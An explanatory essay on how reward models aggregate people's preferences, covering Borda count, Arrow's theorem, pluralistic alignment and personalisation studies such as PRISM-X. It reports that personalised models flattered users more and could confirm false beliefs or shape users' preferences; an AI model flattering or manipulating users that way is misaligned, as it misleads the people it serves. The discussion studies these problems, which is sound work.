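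Recruiting more people doesn't help much if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, to choose between answers to everyday requests such as travel advice. The researchers prepared answers that reflected opposite values on the two World Values Survey scales, traditional to secular and survival to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the models covered. The main analysis left out cases where people preferred an ordinary answer from Llama, Meta's model, so it may understate how many are content with what models already offer.

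In a typical dataset, the people choosing would rarely have seen a traditional answer. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one, compared with 60% when they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". They then used PRISM's prompts to train models to favour each kind of value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers did little better than chance against the untrained ones, but those trained on the more varied answers usually won 70% to 90% of comparisons. A language model both made the choices and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a value when the answers are varied, but not how well they would learn it from real people's choices.

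OpenAI's survey influenced a company's policy most directly. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers as the participants, using the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

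The 80% may be too high, because the model doing the ranking was trained on human preferences and could have applied the Spec in a way that favoured popular answers. Participants also never saw the proposed rules, so they couldn't say whether OpenAI had understood their views. OpenAI had collected some evidence of their reasons by asking them to rate possible features of an answer from −10 to 10 and to add features of their own.

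OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, with collective alignment as one way for the public to influence it. In OpenAI's survey, people commented indirectly on rules that the company had already written and could decline to change. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) involved the public earlier in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They gathered people's views on the online platform Polis, turned those views into written principles, and trained a language model to follow the principles.

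### The voting rule inside the reward model

The reward model has to reduce people's choices to one score per answer, however many people take part. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard training does this by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

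Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most people rank A first, so A beats each rival by a majority, but B has the highest sum and wins. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these shares gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do. B's score is about 0.3 points higher than A's, so strong training (β = 10) would make B about 20 times as likely as A if the two were equally likely before training.

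B wins because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had shown people only A and B, A would have won by 60 to 40. Including C changes the result even though it is nobody's favourite. A language model's output usually determines which answers people compare.

Adding near-copies of an answer can change the result again. If the developer adds three paraphrases of B that people like exactly as much as the original, A's sum rises to 3.0 and B's to only 2.9, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone must first define how similar two answers must be to count as close.

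Whether B *should* win depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose the 60% value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B's average value is then 9.4 and A's is 6. But if the 60% value B at 1 instead of 9, and the 40% value B at 10, C at 9 and A at 8, then A averages 9.2 and B averages 4.6. Everyone's ranking is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons like these.

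Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would score answers higher if they left the grants out, although the minority who need them would lose far more than the majority would gain. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, but the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

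Many developers first reduce the votes on each pair of answers to a single majority label, treating the minority as noise. This seemingly technical decision can replace Borda count with the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. In the example, A beats two others, B beats one and C beats none, so A wins.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, the sums become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A wins. Contractors who will never use the model have little reason to do this, but an organised group could have a reason to if it knew that a public survey would help set a chatbot's political behaviour.

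The Borda result holds exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score each answer independently. Real reward models generalise from limited data, so the scores they give different answers depend on each other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can give the lower score to the one of two answers that every annotator prefers, which Borda count would never do.

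Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each answer, to show where people or instructions conflict. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the labels favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. A standard reward model preferred the unsafe answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so for 13%, and was only slightly less accurate at recognising helpful answers. This makes it safer to combine conflicting labels, but the developer still chooses to give the least favourable judgements more influence.

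### Why no voting rule is neutral

Borda count's sensitivity to C might seem to be a good reason to look for a better rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what such a search can find. With at least three options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all of these conditions:

- the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings
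- it always produces a complete and consistent collective ranking
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking
- the collective order of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Borda count breaks the last condition, because C affects whether A or B comes first. Deciding each pair by majority vote meets that condition but can break the second. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. A majority prefers A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8), so the majority preferences form a cycle. Three well-known rules each pick a different winner.

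| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second place | C (25), B (24), A (20) |
| Instant runoff | Remove the option with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Follow the majorities, but drop the narrowest one if they form a circle | B, C, A |

The choice of rule is therefore a value judgement, for example about whether a broadly acceptable compromise should beat the favourite of a larger group. There are still reasons to prefer some rules over others, despite Arrow's theorem. A rule that ignores unanimous preferences is hard to defend, and a developer can have good reasons to choose a rule whose result doesn't change when near-copies of an option are added.

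Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so a developer could try to avoid it by collecting scores, as PRISM did. But the developer then has to assume that one person's 80 means the same as another's, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people. Scoring also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people rate an answer 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0 instead, the third person lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6 either way, but it also ignores how strongly that person objects.

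### Several answers, or one for each user

Developers can avoid some of these choices if a model doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this.

In *Overton pluralism*, the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. A chatbot asked whether euthanasia should be legal could set out the main positions and the reasons for each. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do this. An earlier system combined a main model with others that represented particular communities.

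Presenting the range of reasonable views suits a user who wants to understand a debate, but not one who wants a short poem or a quick decision. It also shifts the dispute to which views count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept that this range may be difficult to define, and public opinion is no more reliable a guide to it than to right and wrong.

*Distributional pluralism* means that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. This is useful for predicting survey results, but it gives users wrong answers to questions of fact. If 30% of a population believes a false claim about vaccines, a model that matches the population will repeat it 30% of the time when asked about it.

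A model can randomise between answers without matching the proportions in a population. Halpern and colleagues discuss the maximal lottery, a rule that mixes answers so that no alternative beats the mixture on average. For Conitzer's 23 voters, it would give B 7 times in 11, A 3 times and C once. In the 60/40 example, it would always give A because a majority prefers A to each alternative, even though 40% of people like A least.

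In *steerable pluralism*, the model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to or the situation calls for it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as one form of this, with the model steered towards an individual user's values. Two grieving users, one religious and one not, could then each get the reply they want.

PRISM-X tested personalisation with 530 real people from 52 countries. They talked to four versions of Llama without knowing which was which, and chose their favourite opening answer.

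| Version | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|
| Trained to adapt to each participant's own earlier choices | 31.8% |
| Trained on all participants' earlier choices together | 28.5% |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% |
| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

After longer conversations, the participants rated the individually trained version only about 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's choices. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what a varied group liked. A stronger test might find a larger benefit from tailoring, because both trained versions used a small model and the median PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons. In Community Alignment, the median is 67.

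Both trained versions also flattered users more and behaved more like a friend than a tool, and participants rated answers with these traits higher. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer also raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. If a correct label only has to report what someone preferred at the time, none of these choices is a mistake. But the participants might have said they didn't want a flattering chatbot if asked directly.

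Personalisation could also entrench false beliefs. If a user thinks the Moon landings were faked and always prefers answers that agree, a reward model for that user would predict their choices accurately and train the chatbot to confirm the mistake. In a shared reward model, other people's choices would probably outweigh theirs. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may reinforce what people already think and that some researchers want limits on it. PRISM-X isn't direct evidence for this concern, because it didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed, and the version trained on everyone's choices was flattering too.

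A developer could let users control tone and length but not facts. That would work for a question about whether the Moon landings happened, but it is less clear whether a reply about abortion should say "fetus" or "unborn child". Somebody still has to decide which parts of an answer users may change. OpenAI wants the "boundaries of personalization" to reflect many perspectives, but it makes the final decision about its own products.

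People also care about how a system learns what they want. PRISM-X participants rated methods that rely on their stated preferences or judgements 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

### Whether preferences are the wrong basis

All these methods are based on the assumption that a model should give people what they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this as a general aim.

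People form preferences from reasons and values, but a recorded choice doesn't include the reasons. One annotator may choose a shorter answer because it is clearer, while another chooses it because it omits an awkward fact. Some values are also hard to compare on a single scale. Someone who can't say how much honesty they would give up for a little comfort may have no settled preference for a reward model to learn.

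Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People adapt to poor circumstances or addictive products, and a chatbot could influence the preferences that its developer then trains it to satisfy. A choice made for one purpose may also be a poor guide to another, since someone who judges which of two answers follows an instruction better hasn't said what kind of assistant would be good for them over several years.

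Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training each AI system to meet standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Under such a standard, a good tutor might refuse to write a student's essay even if the student would prefer it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward from preferences is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to balance cost against comfort.

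One reply is to use the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This would deal with the invented citation, and perhaps with some flattery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution but argue that it doesn't settle what to do when people's values change. Someone who becomes religious may want a different kind of comfort than before, though neither their earlier nor their later self need be better informed about which kind to want.

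PRISM-X offers some evidence that this problem may be less common than it sounds. After two years, 92% of participants agreed that their written description of how an AI should behave still reflected their wishes, although far more of them were using chatbots daily. But people may be reluctant to disown what they wrote, and someone's choices between particular answers can change even if their general wish for honesty stays the same.

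Another reply is that people who disagree about answers will also disagree about standards, such as whether a good assistant should volunteer a warning about a user's diet. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about written constitutions for AI, which also have to combine people's conflicting principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look for standards that everyone could accept, much as Rawls did for political rules, and would let different systems follow different standards. Fewer disputes might then need a vote. But if the people affected can't agree, the company that builds the assistant will probably define what makes an assistant good, and may overrule what its adult users want.

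Preferences and standards can also be used together. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having annotators justify their rankings by saying how well each answer meets principles from a fixed list. A system could then learn to rate answers on each principle separately and to combine the ratings. If an annotator preferred a flattering answer and rated it highly for honesty, another person could challenge that rating by pointing to the false compliment. There may be no such way to correct someone who cares more about kindness than honesty, and the system would still need a rule for combining that person's priorities with everyone else's.
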